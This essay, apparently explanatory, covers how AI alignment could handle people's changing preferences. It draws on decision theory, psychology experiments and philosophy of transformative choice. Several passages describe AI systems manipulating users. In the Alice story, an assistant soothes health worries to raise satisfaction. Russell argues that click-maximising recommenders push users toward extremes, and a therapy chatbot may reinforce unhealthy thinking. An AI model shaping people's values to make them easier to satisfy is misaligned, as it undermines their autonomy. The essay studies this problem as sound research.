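# How AI should follow changing human values without manipulating them

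## What is the problem?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people want them to. Most of its methods treat what a person wants as fixed, but people change their minds as they age, fall ill, hear arguments and meet other people, and AI systems can also cause these changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a woman called Alice. Because of health problems, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard what she said earlier and help her order fast food. Both instructions come from Alice, and she gave the first because she expected to make requests like the second.

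Carroll and colleagues then retell the story, adding that developers have trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about her health brought more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. She routinely eats badly, feels no guilt about it, and is truly satisfied. By the end of the story she approves of what happened, though at the beginning she might have called it manipulation.

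The assistant faces a different task in each story. If Alice has changed her mind by herself, it has to follow the change, or at least decide how much weight to give her old instruction. It also has to avoid changing her mind merely because she would then be easier to satisfy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of Carroll's co-authors, makes the same division in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He describes deciding on behalf of someone whose preferences change as a philosophical problem, and ensuring that AI systems have no incentive to change those preferences as a practical one. The two tasks are hard to separate in use because Alice's request for fast food is the same in both stories. The assistant can't tell from the wording whether she changed her mind on her own or because of its earlier remarks.

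### Where the methods assume a person who does not change

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes or actions at a given time. This evening, for example, Alice ranks a burger above a salad. A value is a broader and more lasting concern, such as health or fairness, that shapes many preferences. Alice may care about her health as much as ever and still order the burger because she has decided that one a month does no harm. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out much of what people care about.

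Computers need something simpler, and the usual choice is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. In reinforcement learning a system tries out actions, and training makes the actions that brought a high reward more likely in future. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) mentions a program that learned to play Atari video games from scratch in this way; in a game, the score can serve as the reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of

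R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , with H terms in all.

Here R is the reward function, s₀ is the starting situation, a₀ is the action the system takes, and s₁ is the situation that results. H is the optimisation horizon, the number of steps ahead that the system counts reward. If H is one, only the immediate result matters. A longer horizon, such as a thousand steps, means the system can favour an action that reduces reward now but increases it by more later.

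The static-preference assumption comes from using the same reward function, R, in every term, so that R has to represent what the person wants from the first step to the last. The situation is one of R's inputs, so R can give an umbrella a high number on a wet day and a low number on a dry one. But it cannot give the same meal, in the same circumstances, one number for the Alice who is trying to eat well and another for the Alice who has stopped trying. An engineer could include Alice's state of mind in the description of the situation, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this does not settle what the best behaviour is, since somebody must still choose which state of mind to use when evaluating the meal.

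The harm from assuming that a person's values stay fixed depends on the task and how long a period it covers. The assumption does no harm in a program that plays Go or plans a route for the afternoon. For an assistant that a person consults every day for years, it amounts to a prediction that the person's values will not change over that time.

Unlike games, most things people want have no built-in score, so developers must get the score, or reward, from people. Recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post, generally use clicks or some other sign of engagement as the reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what a person does and infers which reward function would explain it. Another method, common for chatbots, is training on human feedback. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a separate program, called a reward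 model, to predict those judgments. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

To get from choices to numbers, researchers often use a formula called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write as

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

The chance that a person makes choice c rises with U, the utility they expect from it (utility is a numerical measure of how much they prefer something). The number β measures how reliably they choose the better option. When β is zero they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they always choose the best option. The formula allows for mistakes, but it treats U as fixed over time. Suppose Alice picks salad over a burger five times in March and a burger over salad five times in June. The best fit to all ten choices gives the two meals equal utility, which implies that Alice has no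 preference, even though she preferred salad in March and burgers in June.

If developers fit a reward model to people's feedback and then train a system against it without updating it, past judgments determine what the system does later. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find that it still relies on the assumption that a reward function exists. They list four assumptions behind alignment with "human rewards", namely that preferences are static, complete, independent of context and independent of other people.

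Recommender systems have a different problem. Their information is current, because each click reflects the user at that moment. But the total reward adds up judgments from a user who may have changed along the way, as if a single reward function, R, had produced them all. Carroll and colleagues argue that details of the training technique then determine which version of the user counts, without anyone having chosen it. To make that choice explicit, they propose a dynamic-reward model, in which the system's actions can change the person's reward function.

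### Russell's statement of the problem

Well before that work, Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, listed changing preferences among the difficulties for his own proposal. He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He proposes instead to build machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. These machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives them a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch them off.

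Russell argues that machines must respond to changes in what people prefer. No sensible person today would want them to carry out the preferences of second-century Roman society, with its gladiators and slaves, and later generations may find present attitudes to animals just as repulsive. Individuals change too. Russell thinks biology partly shapes what people want, but that the rest comes from culture and family, and that adults keep changing under the influence of the media, government, friends, employers and their own experiences. In his account, every experience modifies a person's preferences. Quanta Magazine, reporting on his work, adds that people also change their minds quickly, with a mood or a change in circumstances that a robot might struggle to detect.

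Russell distinguishes preference *updates* from preference *changes*, which look alike from outside. In an update, a person learns what she preferred all along. For example, someone who has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, can find out whether she likes it by eating some. In a change, she comes to want something different without learning anything about herself, as can happen in extreme cases with drugs or brain surgery. Russell concedes that the line is sometimes hard to draw. The distinction matters for a machine meant to learn what people want, because an update gives it better information about the same preferences, while a change gives it different preferences to learn.

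Changing preferences raise two problems, according to *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022). The first is whether a decision should be based on the preferences a person has when she makes it or those she will have during and after what follows. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over the years. Medicine already faces this problem, since people's wishes about treatment and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they are seriously ill. The second problem is that there seems to be no rational ground for changing preferences at all. If someone prefers A to B, and knows that an experience would make her prefer B to A, she seems to have no reason to go through with it, because she would end up choosing what she now does not want. Russell still does not treat the capacity to change as a flaw, since newborn infants lack the rich preferences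 of adults and could not acquire them without changing.

Russell says an intelligent machine might set out to modify people's preferences because this would make them easier to satisfy. His example is a social media algorithm that maximises click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it presents. The algorithm can look for items the user already likes, but Russell says it does better on this objective by changing the user so that her clicks become more predictable. He says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so the algorithm gains by moving people towards extremes.

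The book states this as fact. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell was slightly more careful, saying that the algorithms "seem to have figured out" how to make predictable clickers by gradually modifying preferences. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing …*, called the claim "pretty bold and surprising", which is fair, because Russell infers the algorithms' behaviour from what would best serve their objective and does not measure anyone's preferences before and after. A system can have an incentive to shift people's preferences without ever having learned how, and the argument about incentives does not depend on how far YouTube or Facebook has shifted anyone's.

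The incentive is not new. Russell remarks in the book that business already accepts the moulding of preferences through advertising, cultural influences and even chemical addiction. Turning to politics, he suggests that many supporters of the Third Reich may not have started out as "genocidal sadists". In the 2022 essay he calls the problem a familiar one, because culture and propaganda shape what people want so that they comply with existing power structures. Someone whose income or office depends on other people's approval can either give them what they want or try to change what they want. Advertisers usually know that they are trying to create a taste, but a click-maximising algorithm needs no such plan. If some pattern of recommendations makes users click more, training will favour that pattern, even if no engineer thought of it.

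### Why the simple answers fail

One simple rule is to obey Alice's latest wish. This respects her as she is now and prevents the assistant from overruling her because of something she said months ago. Russell takes a similar view. He wants machines to implement the current preferences of current humans, not those of designers who may be long dead. But if a system is scored on Alice's satisfaction by whatever standard she holds at the time, it can succeed either by giving her what she wants or by getting her to want what is easy to supply. An assistant that talked her out of her worries would score well. The incentive to do this comes from counting her later satisfaction as reward. An assistant that only carried out each order, and was not rewarded for how later ones turned out, would not have this particular reason to influence what she asks for next.

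The opposite rule is to keep following the original wish. An assistant that judges everything by what Alice wanted at the outset gains nothing from her later approval, so it seems to have no motive to win it. Sometimes this policy is clearly right. Russell recalls Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and ordered them to ignore his pleas while he listened. Alice's original instruction has the same form. As a general rule, though, it treats every later change of mind like Ulysses' pleas, as something to ignore. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a reward model from the current preferences of a user, Charlie, and then train the chatbot to score well by it over long conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot can be expected to encourage them, even if he would have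 come to question them on his own. The rule also doesn't stop the system from influencing him, because a system that serves his old preferences may do best by keeping them in place, an effect known as preference lock-in.

Russell calls a ban on machines affecting preferences at all "completely impossible", because machines alter people's experiences and experiences alter preferences. A useful household robot would probably change what its owner wants simply by being there. He suggests that machines should instead learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their views about which processes of change are acceptable. A person might expect travelling widely or thinking hard alone to improve their preferences, without knowing beforehand what those preferences will be, but few people would expect a head injury to do so.

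## How do people's preferences change, and can real change be told from noise?

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well, and some weeks later she orders a burger. She may have read that the restaurant's salad has more calories, or she may be very hungry. She may have stopped caring about her diet. Or she may like the burger and the salad about equally and pick between them more or less at random. The order looks the same in each case, but the assistant should revise its view of what she values only if she has stopped caring about her diet.

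### Four explanations of one burger

The Boltzmann formula makes it easier to see how these explanations differ. For a choice between two meals it becomes

P(burger) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(E[U(burger)] − E[U(salad)]))).

Reading about the calories changes the expectation, E, because Alice now expects different results from the same meals. Hunger changes the utilities, U, until she has eaten. If she stops caring about her diet, U changes and stays changed. If nothing about her has changed, she will still order the burger sometimes, as long as β is finite. An observer can't tell from one order which of these happened, and so needs more data.

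*Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023), a book on decision theory, illustrates the effect of new information with two lottery tickets. Someone who has to pick one doesn't care which she gets until she reads in the newspaper that the left-hand ticket has won, and then she strongly prefers it. Strohmaier and Messerli call this new preference derived, because it follows from a belief and another preference, in this case the preference for a winning ticket that she had all along. They call a preference fundamental if no other preference justifies it. One way to check that a preference is derived is to take the information away again. If she hears that the newspaper misprinted the number, she should go back to not caring.

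News can also change fundamental preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who loses her taste for social events after learning from a letter that a loved one has died. Her taste changed even though she hadn't learned that parties were a poor way to get what she wanted. So an observer who knows only that a preference changed after some news can't yet tell whether that preference was fundamental.

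Hunger and arousal reliably alter how impatient people are and how they judge risks, according to research that Kanwal and Tran (2026) review in *Constructive Alignment*. To detect such a passing influence, an observer has to ask the same question when the person is hungry and when she has eaten, preferably several times. A preference caused by hunger should come and go with it. Preferences can also shift as a reward gets closer. People often plan to wait for a better reward while both options are distant, then take the lesser one once it is immediately available. If Alice picks salad whenever she orders a day ahead and a burger whenever she orders at the table, her behaviour follows a stable pattern, but an observer who saw only her orders at the table wouldn't know that she chooses salad in advance.

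The economist Samuel Bowles argues in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that, to count as a lasting change, a new preference should explain behaviour outside the situation that produced it. He borrows an example from the psychologist Leon Festinger, in which a factory worker is promoted to foreman. Festinger expected the man to adopt other foremen's opinions fairly quickly, because his old opinions would clash with his new duties. If he voices the new opinions only at the factory, he may be doing so because it benefits him as a foreman. If he still holds them after he has left the job, his values have probably changed.

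Randomness is the easiest of the four to measure. A researcher repeats a question within minutes, before the person has eaten or learned anything new, and uses how often the answers disagree as a baseline. If answers a month apart disagree no more often than answers ten minutes apart, there is no sign of change. If they disagree more often, and mostly in one direction, something besides noise is causing the difference. Records of clicks and purchases rarely allow this comparison, because people seldom face the same choice twice in a few minutes.

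### What changes people

Age is the most familiar cause of changing preferences. Kanwal and Tran report that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older people give more weight to emotionally important relationships. Studies that follow the same people over time also find changes in personality consistent with growing self-control. Following the same people is important because a survey from a single year might show that 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds disagree, but not whether people change as they age or the two groups grew up with different values.

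According to Kanwal and Tran's summary, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that early-life conditions shape people's core values, and that a society's values shift as new generations replace old ones. Large surveys across countries find differences between generations that are associated with economic security and stable institutions. If Inglehart is right, a society's average answer can change a good deal without anyone changing their mind. Kanwal and Tran give the direction of these changes but not their size, so we can't use their review to estimate how quickly a model of a person or a population would go out of date.

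Habit works over shorter periods. Bowles cites research on mere exposure, which finds that people come to like things they encounter repeatedly, and he argues that these likings can become permanent. He compares acquiring a preference to picking up an accent. People are born liking sweet tastes and disliking bitter ones and pain, but they learn almost all their adult likes and dislikes. Bowles also quotes an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, who gave people tasks for less than four hours and then found changes in their attitudes to apparently unrelated matters, including family life. This meets his requirement that a change carry over to new situations. But changes that appear this quickly may also fade quickly, and the passage he quotes doesn't say how long these lasted.

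People's choices can also change their preferences. After choosing between two things, people often value the one they picked more and the one they rejected less. Kanwal and Tran add that this happens mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Some of the effect could come from poor measurement. If a woman rates two holidays equally and then picks Greece, she may have liked Greece slightly better all along, and her higher rating afterwards may just be more accurate. Kanwal and Tran also cite brain-imaging studies in which difficult choices led to lasting changes in how the brain represents value, which suggests that poor measurement doesn't explain the whole effect.

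The way a question is asked can affect the answer. In a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when its results were described as a survival rate than as a death rate. People also express different preferences when they choose between options, rate them or price them. Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling a ranking they already had. This makes noise harder to identify, because an inconsistent answer may be a slip by someone who knows what she wants or may come from someone who has not yet formed a preference. In the second case, a better measurement would not find one.

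### Could tastes be stable after all?

Some economists have argued that tastes can appear to change when they haven't. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They thought an economist who explained behaviour by a change of taste had given up too early and should have kept looking for a change in prices or incomes.

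To make this work, Stigler and Becker assume that people don't want goods for their own sake. They want things that they produce from goods, using their own time and skill. A music lover wants the appreciation of music, which they write as

M = M(t, S),

where M is the amount of appreciation, t is the time she spends on music, and S is the skill she has built up, which they call consumption capital. Listening today adds to S tomorrow. After years of concerts she gets more out of an hour's listening, so appreciation costs her less time and she consumes more of it. Her utility function gives the same value to music throughout.

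Heroin works the other way in their model. Each dose reduces the euphoria the user can get from the next. If he wants euphoria almost regardless of its cost, he takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria, and again his tastes stay the same.

They treat habit as a way of saving effort. Suppose a shopper searches for the cheapest supplier and then keeps going back to the same one. Each search costs C, the best price is p, and the price she pays creeps up by a fraction δ with each purchase after the search. She keeps her total costs lowest by searching again after about

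r = √(2C / δp)

purchases. If a search costs twice as much as the product and the price creeps up by 1% a time, r is 20. To a bystander she looks loyal to the shop. Stigler and Becker explain the conservatism of older people in a similar way: they have fewer years left in which to benefit from learning new skills. In their view even advertising leaves tastes alone, because it works by changing what buyers believe, rightly or wrongly, they will get from a product.

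Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could directly prove their thesis that tastes are stable, and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that fitting the behaviour isn't enough, because models with changing tastes can fit it too. They argue that heroin acts on the nervous system, and if preferences are states of the nervous system, it would be surprising if heavy use left all the fundamental ones intact. They make the same point about growing up and pregnancy. They also doubt that stable tastes are a simpler explanation, since Stigler and Becker need a stock of "euphoria capital" and a particular kind of demand to explain one addiction. This seems right as an argument against ruling out changes of taste altogether. But in many cases, perhaps including fashion, new information or experience explains what looked like a new taste, and Strohmaier and Messerli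 advise taking such explanations seriously.

Later economists have let tastes vary. Becker (1996) himself went on to write a book about how preferences and values form. In *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, people's attitudes to risk depend on how much market risk they have been exposed to. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, go further and let people choose the worldview by which they will judge their experiences. The online appendix by Bernheim and colleagues (2020) includes a problem in which a person with worldview α picks a new one, α′, to maximise

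(1 − λ) U(α′, z(α′)) + λ U(α, z(α′)).

Here z(α′) is what she would do if she held the new worldview. The first term is the value of that action under the new worldview, and the second is its value under her present one. If λ is one, only her present worldview counts, and she has no reason to adopt another that would make her act differently. If λ is zero, she picks whichever worldview will leave her most satisfied, much as Alice's assistant did on her behalf. In the problem Bernheim and colleagues solve, people on either side of a threshold move to opposite extremes.

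The choice between these models may matter little for predicting what someone will do next, since accumulated experience can count as part of the situation. It matters more for judging whether a change was good for the person. Stigler and Becker conclude that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than he would be if someone had stopped him. They can conclude this because, in their model, a single utility function covers his whole life. If heroin changes that function, the conclusion depends on whether we use his tastes from before or after the change.

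### Asking the same question again

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) examines how much people's moral judgments change over a week or two. Members of the public chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five, which took them a little over eight days on average.

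Each session contained 60 choices. The same six cases appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the patients so that people would not recognise the repeats. In the two easiest cases, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two with the most trade-offs, the facts split four against four.

Keswani and colleagues define response stability as the share of times a person gives her more common answer to a repeated case. Someone who sees a case ten times and chooses Patient A eight times scores 0.8. On average, people departed from their more common answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would do so about 38% of the time, so people were far from guessing, even on the hard cases.

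Answers were less stable on cases that people found difficult. Keswani and colleagues counted a case as difficult for a person if her other choices suggested that she valued the two patients almost equally. Answers were also less stable among people who weighed more of the facts, and modestly less stable among people who took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise. The link to difficulty is weak evidence for that, because the Boltzmann formula predicts the same link for a person whose preferences never change. She picks the patient she prefers less 6% of the time if β times the difference in utility is 2.75, and 20% of the time if it is 1.4. Fixed preferences and a constant amount of noise could therefore produce the whole range of response stability. The stability measure also combines repeats within a session with repeats days apart,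 although comparing the two would be the most direct way to separate noise from change.

Model stability comes closer to measuring change. For every person and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the 60 answers, which estimated how much weight she gave to each fact. They then had the models from two sessions predict her choices in 10,000 random cases and computed

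(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two models agree on 85% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.7. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so two models of a person whose preferences hadn't changed would still disagree somewhat. That error should be about the same after two days as after eight, but Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew. The correlation was small (−0.12) but unlikely to be due to chance.

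The researchers also split people at the median on both measures. The 147 who were stable on both tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been getting tired and taking a short cut, in which case a system should learn from their earlier answers, or working out what mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones. The 153 who were unstable on both measures kept using many facts and changed the weights a lot from session to session. They also answered faster than the 55 people whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable, which may mean they were thinking less carefully.

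Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on each person's own answers, and a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. One of the personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, which did worse than the personal models for every group. Noise alone would produce a gap like this, since no model can reliably predict answers that vary at random.

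The better evidence of change is that predictions for the most unstable group got worse with time. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors increased with the number of choices since training in three of four comparisons, and the fourth fell just short of statistical significance. A constant amount of noise would not cause this increase, but growing boredom or a real change in people's moral views could.

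Choices alone can't show which of these explanations is right. Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning preferences from choices, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Their participants were lay people judging imaginary patients, and the analysis excludes two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks because they did not complete three sessions. The people who stayed may have been more consistent than those who left.

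Eight days, or even two weeks, is also too short to observe maturation, which takes years. A shift from one week to the next may be gone a month later. To detect lasting change, researchers would have to give the same people the same cases repeatedly over several years, ask for their reasons each time, and check whether any new priorities also appeared in decisions unrelated to kidneys.

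## When a person's earlier and later preferences disagree, which should count?

Suppose years of repeated questions showed that Alice's taste for fast food was a real and lasting change. Her assistant would still have to decide whether to act on what she wanted before or what she wants now. Philosophers mostly discuss this as a problem people face in their own lives, when a choice such as having a child will change what they want. Their answers also matter to anyone who helps another person choose.

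To compare the answers, suppose Nadia is choosing between career A and career B. Today she rates A 10 and B 4, where a higher number means she wants it more. Either career would change her preferences. After some years in A, she would rate A only 3, while after some years in B, she would rate B 9.

| | Career A | Career B |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia today | 10 | 4 |
| Nadia after years in A | 3 | |
| Nadia after years in B | | 9 |

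By her present preferences Nadia should choose A, and by the ones she would have later she should choose B. If the two count equally, each career totals 13. If her present self gets a weight of w and her later self gets the rest, the totals are

A: 10w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 7w

B: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

so A wins only if w is more than one half.

### The case for the present self

Nadia can only choose based on what she cares about at the time. She may care about her future happiness, but that concern is already part of the 10 and the 4, so adding her later self's score seems to count it twice. Pettigrew (2018) adds in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that if someone would happily undergo any change of values that left them better satisfied afterwards, it is hard to see in what sense they value anything now.

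This view goes wrong if it makes her present tastes decide what she gets in the distant future. Pettigrew imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a theme park at age 90 if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at 90, so he would be foolish to accept. A defender of the present self can reply that Erik wants enjoyment at every age, and that the rides will no longer provide it when he is 90. Pettigrew accepts this reply for Erik and for his own brother, who hated broccoli and joked that he didn't want to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it.

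The reply works less well for Aneri, who is choosing between a job in the police and one in conservation. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and she expects police work to make her value conformity much more. The desire she most plausibly keeps throughout is to get whatever she prefers at the time. But if that is all she wants, she should accept any change of values, however large, that leaves her a little better satisfied.

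If only Nadia's present self counts, someone helping her can correct her factual mistakes and ask whether she has thought about her later life. But if she answers that she doesn't care what happens to her at 60, the helper has no further grounds for objecting, which many people find hard to accept.

### Counting every self

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reasons do not depend on the time at which a person considers them. Someone who will need to speak Italian in six weeks has a reason to start learning it today, even if she feels no desire to. Nagel thought that anyone who denies this fails to see herself as one person who exists at many times, of which the present is only one. On this view, a helper should speak up for her later self, who can't yet do so. Nagel recognised that the case is harder when a person expects to adopt values that she now thinks worthless.

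Past preferences are also a problem for the view that all of a person's selves count equally. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she has lost that desire completely and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If all her selves count equally, her many years of wanting to be a musician might outweigh her current wish to study physics. One answer is that many desires, such as a wish to hear a particular song, apply only while a person has them. This doesn't cover every case, since people who ask for a certain kind of funeral intend the request to apply even after they can no longer want anything.

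Derek Parfit questioned whether a person's past, present and future selves should count equally. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked why a person who may favour herself over strangers may not also favour herself today over herself in forty years. Memory, intention and character connect her to that later self, and these connections can be strong or weak. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit had already argued that past commitments also bind less when the connections are weaker. His argument supports giving more weight to selves who are more like the present one.

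Pettigrew develops the idea of weighting earlier and later preferences into a method for making choices. Pettigrew explains elsewhere that the person choosing should think of herself as a collective of selves with different values. She uses her present beliefs to judge how likely each possible life is, and scores each life by taking a weighted average of how highly her selves within it would value it.

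In Pettigrew's example, Aneri now values a police career at 3 and a conservation career at 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value that career at 10, but if she went into conservation, she would still value it at 5. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α, she should join the police when 3α + 10(1 − α) is more than 5, which means α must be below 5/7. The method lets her choose a career she now values less, but doesn't require her to do so whenever she would later value it more. She still has to choose α, and people who agree on every other number could reach opposite decisions by choosing different weights.

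According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul objects that the method treats a person's future selves like other people whose votes she has to count. Paul thinks that Aneri needs to be able to see the police officer she might become as herself, and that a formula for combining votes doesn't help her do that.

### Are the numbers on the same scale?

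The totals mean something only if a 9 from one self is as strong a preference as a 9 from another. Economists usually measure strength of preference with gambles. They give a person's worst outcome the number a and her best the number b. For any outcome in between, they find the probability p at which she would be equally happy with that outcome for certain or with a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Her utility for the outcome is then

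(1 − p)a + pb.

They may choose any a and b, as long as b is larger than a. So doubling all the numbers for the Nadia who chose B would describe her preferences equally well, but it would raise career B's total from 13 to 22.

One way to set the scale is to give everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise his utility for lemon ice cream just by imagining a worse torture. Another way is to find things that a person values equally before and after she changes. Aneri's liking for chocolate and vanilla ice cream doesn't qualify, because a full description of a life that includes ice cream also includes how much conformity it involves, so her valuation of every such life changes when she joins the police. The economist John Harsanyi suggested using empathy, by asking whether one would rather be one person in one situation or another person in another.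 Pettigrew doubts that people can do this in the cases where they most need to. For example, a childless man may be unable to judge whether losing his own job now would be worse than being a father whose child had lost hers. Pettigrew proposes his own scaling method, but according to the encyclopedia, whether any such comparison succeeds is an open question.

The result can also depend on how much detail a person uses to describe the outcomes. In one example, Pettigrew considers adopting a girl called Sophie, and expects to grow attached to whichever personality he thinks she probably has. At every stage he would value being her parent at 2 and not adopting at 1, so he should adopt. But suppose he lists her possible personalities separately and gives equal weight to his selves at three different times. Some of those selves would have grown attached to a mistaken idea of Sophie and would value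 her real personality at −10, so adopting scores 0 and he should not adopt. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves cares about.

### Selves who may never exist

The equal-weight tie between Nadia's careers also depends on each later self scoring only the career she chose. Suppose each scores both. The Nadia who chose A is disillusioned and gives B 8, while the Nadia who chose B has lost interest in A and gives it 1. If all three selves count equally, A gets 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 and B gets 4 + 8 + 9 = 21. But only one of the two later selves will ever exist, and it is strange to let the other outvote her.

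The encyclopedia describes an alternative by the philosopher R. A. Briggs, which counts the preferences a person actually has at any time and leaves out those she would have had only if she had chosen differently. If Nadia chooses A, the selves who exist prefer A by 13 to 12, and if she chooses B, the selves who exist prefer B by 13 to 11. Either choice is right once she has made it, so this approach doesn't help her decide.

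In other cases, a person will later prefer whichever option they didn't choose. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think it a failure and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, by which it would have been a success, and wish she had.

Counting the preferences of possible selves can favor creating contented ones. Suppose a treatment would leave Nadia delighted to sit in an empty room. She rates this life 0 today and would rate it 20 after the treatment, so it beats both careers if her present and later selves get equal weight. The assistant that soothed Alice raised the same problem. A helper can avoid it by giving the present self more weight, but the more weight that self gets, the harder it becomes to recommend any change.

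Carroll and colleagues use the term normative ambiguity for situations in which no single policy is best by all the preferences a person could come to have. Nadia's choice is an example because she prefers A today but both her later selves would prefer B. Carroll and colleagues add that people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory that resolves such conflicts. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't explain how people do it.

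### Does the later self know better?

After ten years in career B, Nadia will know what it is like, whereas today she is guessing. This is a good reason to trust her later 9 over her current 4 if she changes her mind because of what she learns, which is a preference update in Russell's sense. But she will know only the career she chose, and the work may also have changed her standards.

Another of Pettigrew's examples shows why later approval isn't enough to justify a choice. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, there will be no risk, but she will have a different child. If she conceives now, she will come to love the child she has and be glad she didn't wait. That later gladness, though sincere, seems a poor reason to conceive now.

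The same difficulty affects nudges, which steer people towards an option while leaving them free to refuse it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, wanted them to leave people better off by their own judgment. In a later paper, Pettigrew considers an objection from Paul and Sunstein that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. People also don't always know more as they get older. The encyclopedia discusses dementia, where carers may have to choose between the wishes a patient recorded earlier and the ones the patient expresses now.

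Paul's work concerns cases where the person choosing can't know what she is choosing. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what it is like in a way nothing else could and also changes her core preferences. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019) begins with an offer from Dracula to become a vampire. His minions, who are already vampires, say it is wonderful. Paul's main real-life example is having a child. She argues that a person who has never had a child can't imagine what it would be like for her, and so can't assign it a value on that basis.

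Several philosophers have replied that people can learn a good deal beforehand. Elizabeth Harman points to people who have helped raise a much younger brother or sister. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what is inside, and it seems rational to look. But Sarah Moss defends Paul's scepticism about such evidence. If half of mothers call childbirth miraculous, a woman can't conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding it miraculous unless she can rule out being in a group with different odds.

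Paul's answer to the box is that people who rely on others' ratings give up choosing by what the experience would be like for them. In a passage quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, she accepts that people can sometimes rationally decide to have a child, and rejects only deciding by imagining the outcomes and scoring them. She suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. Wanting to discover this seems a weak reason to have a child, who has interests of her own. It also doesn't help Nadia choose, because both careers would be a discovery.

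A careers adviser who had followed thousands of people's careers might predict Nadia's later scores better than she could. Paul's argument suggests that the adviser should give her the figures, explain how people like her differ from the average, and leave the decision to her. But if the figures showed that almost everyone in career A was miserable, the adviser would have good reason to warn her strongly against it.

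### Small steps and half-understood goals

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that ordinary decision theory has limits, as Newton's physics does, and applies only to medium-sized decisions. *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (Oxford University Press, 2021) gives planning the week's groceries as an example of a medium decision, and taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes as an example of a small one, which needs no reasons. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit calls a decision big if it changes a person's core beliefs and desires, the person can't reverse it, and they know both of these things when they make it. The rejected option also stays with the person, who may measure their life against it. Her examples include Edward VIII's abdication and a gifted young person's choice between the piano and physics.

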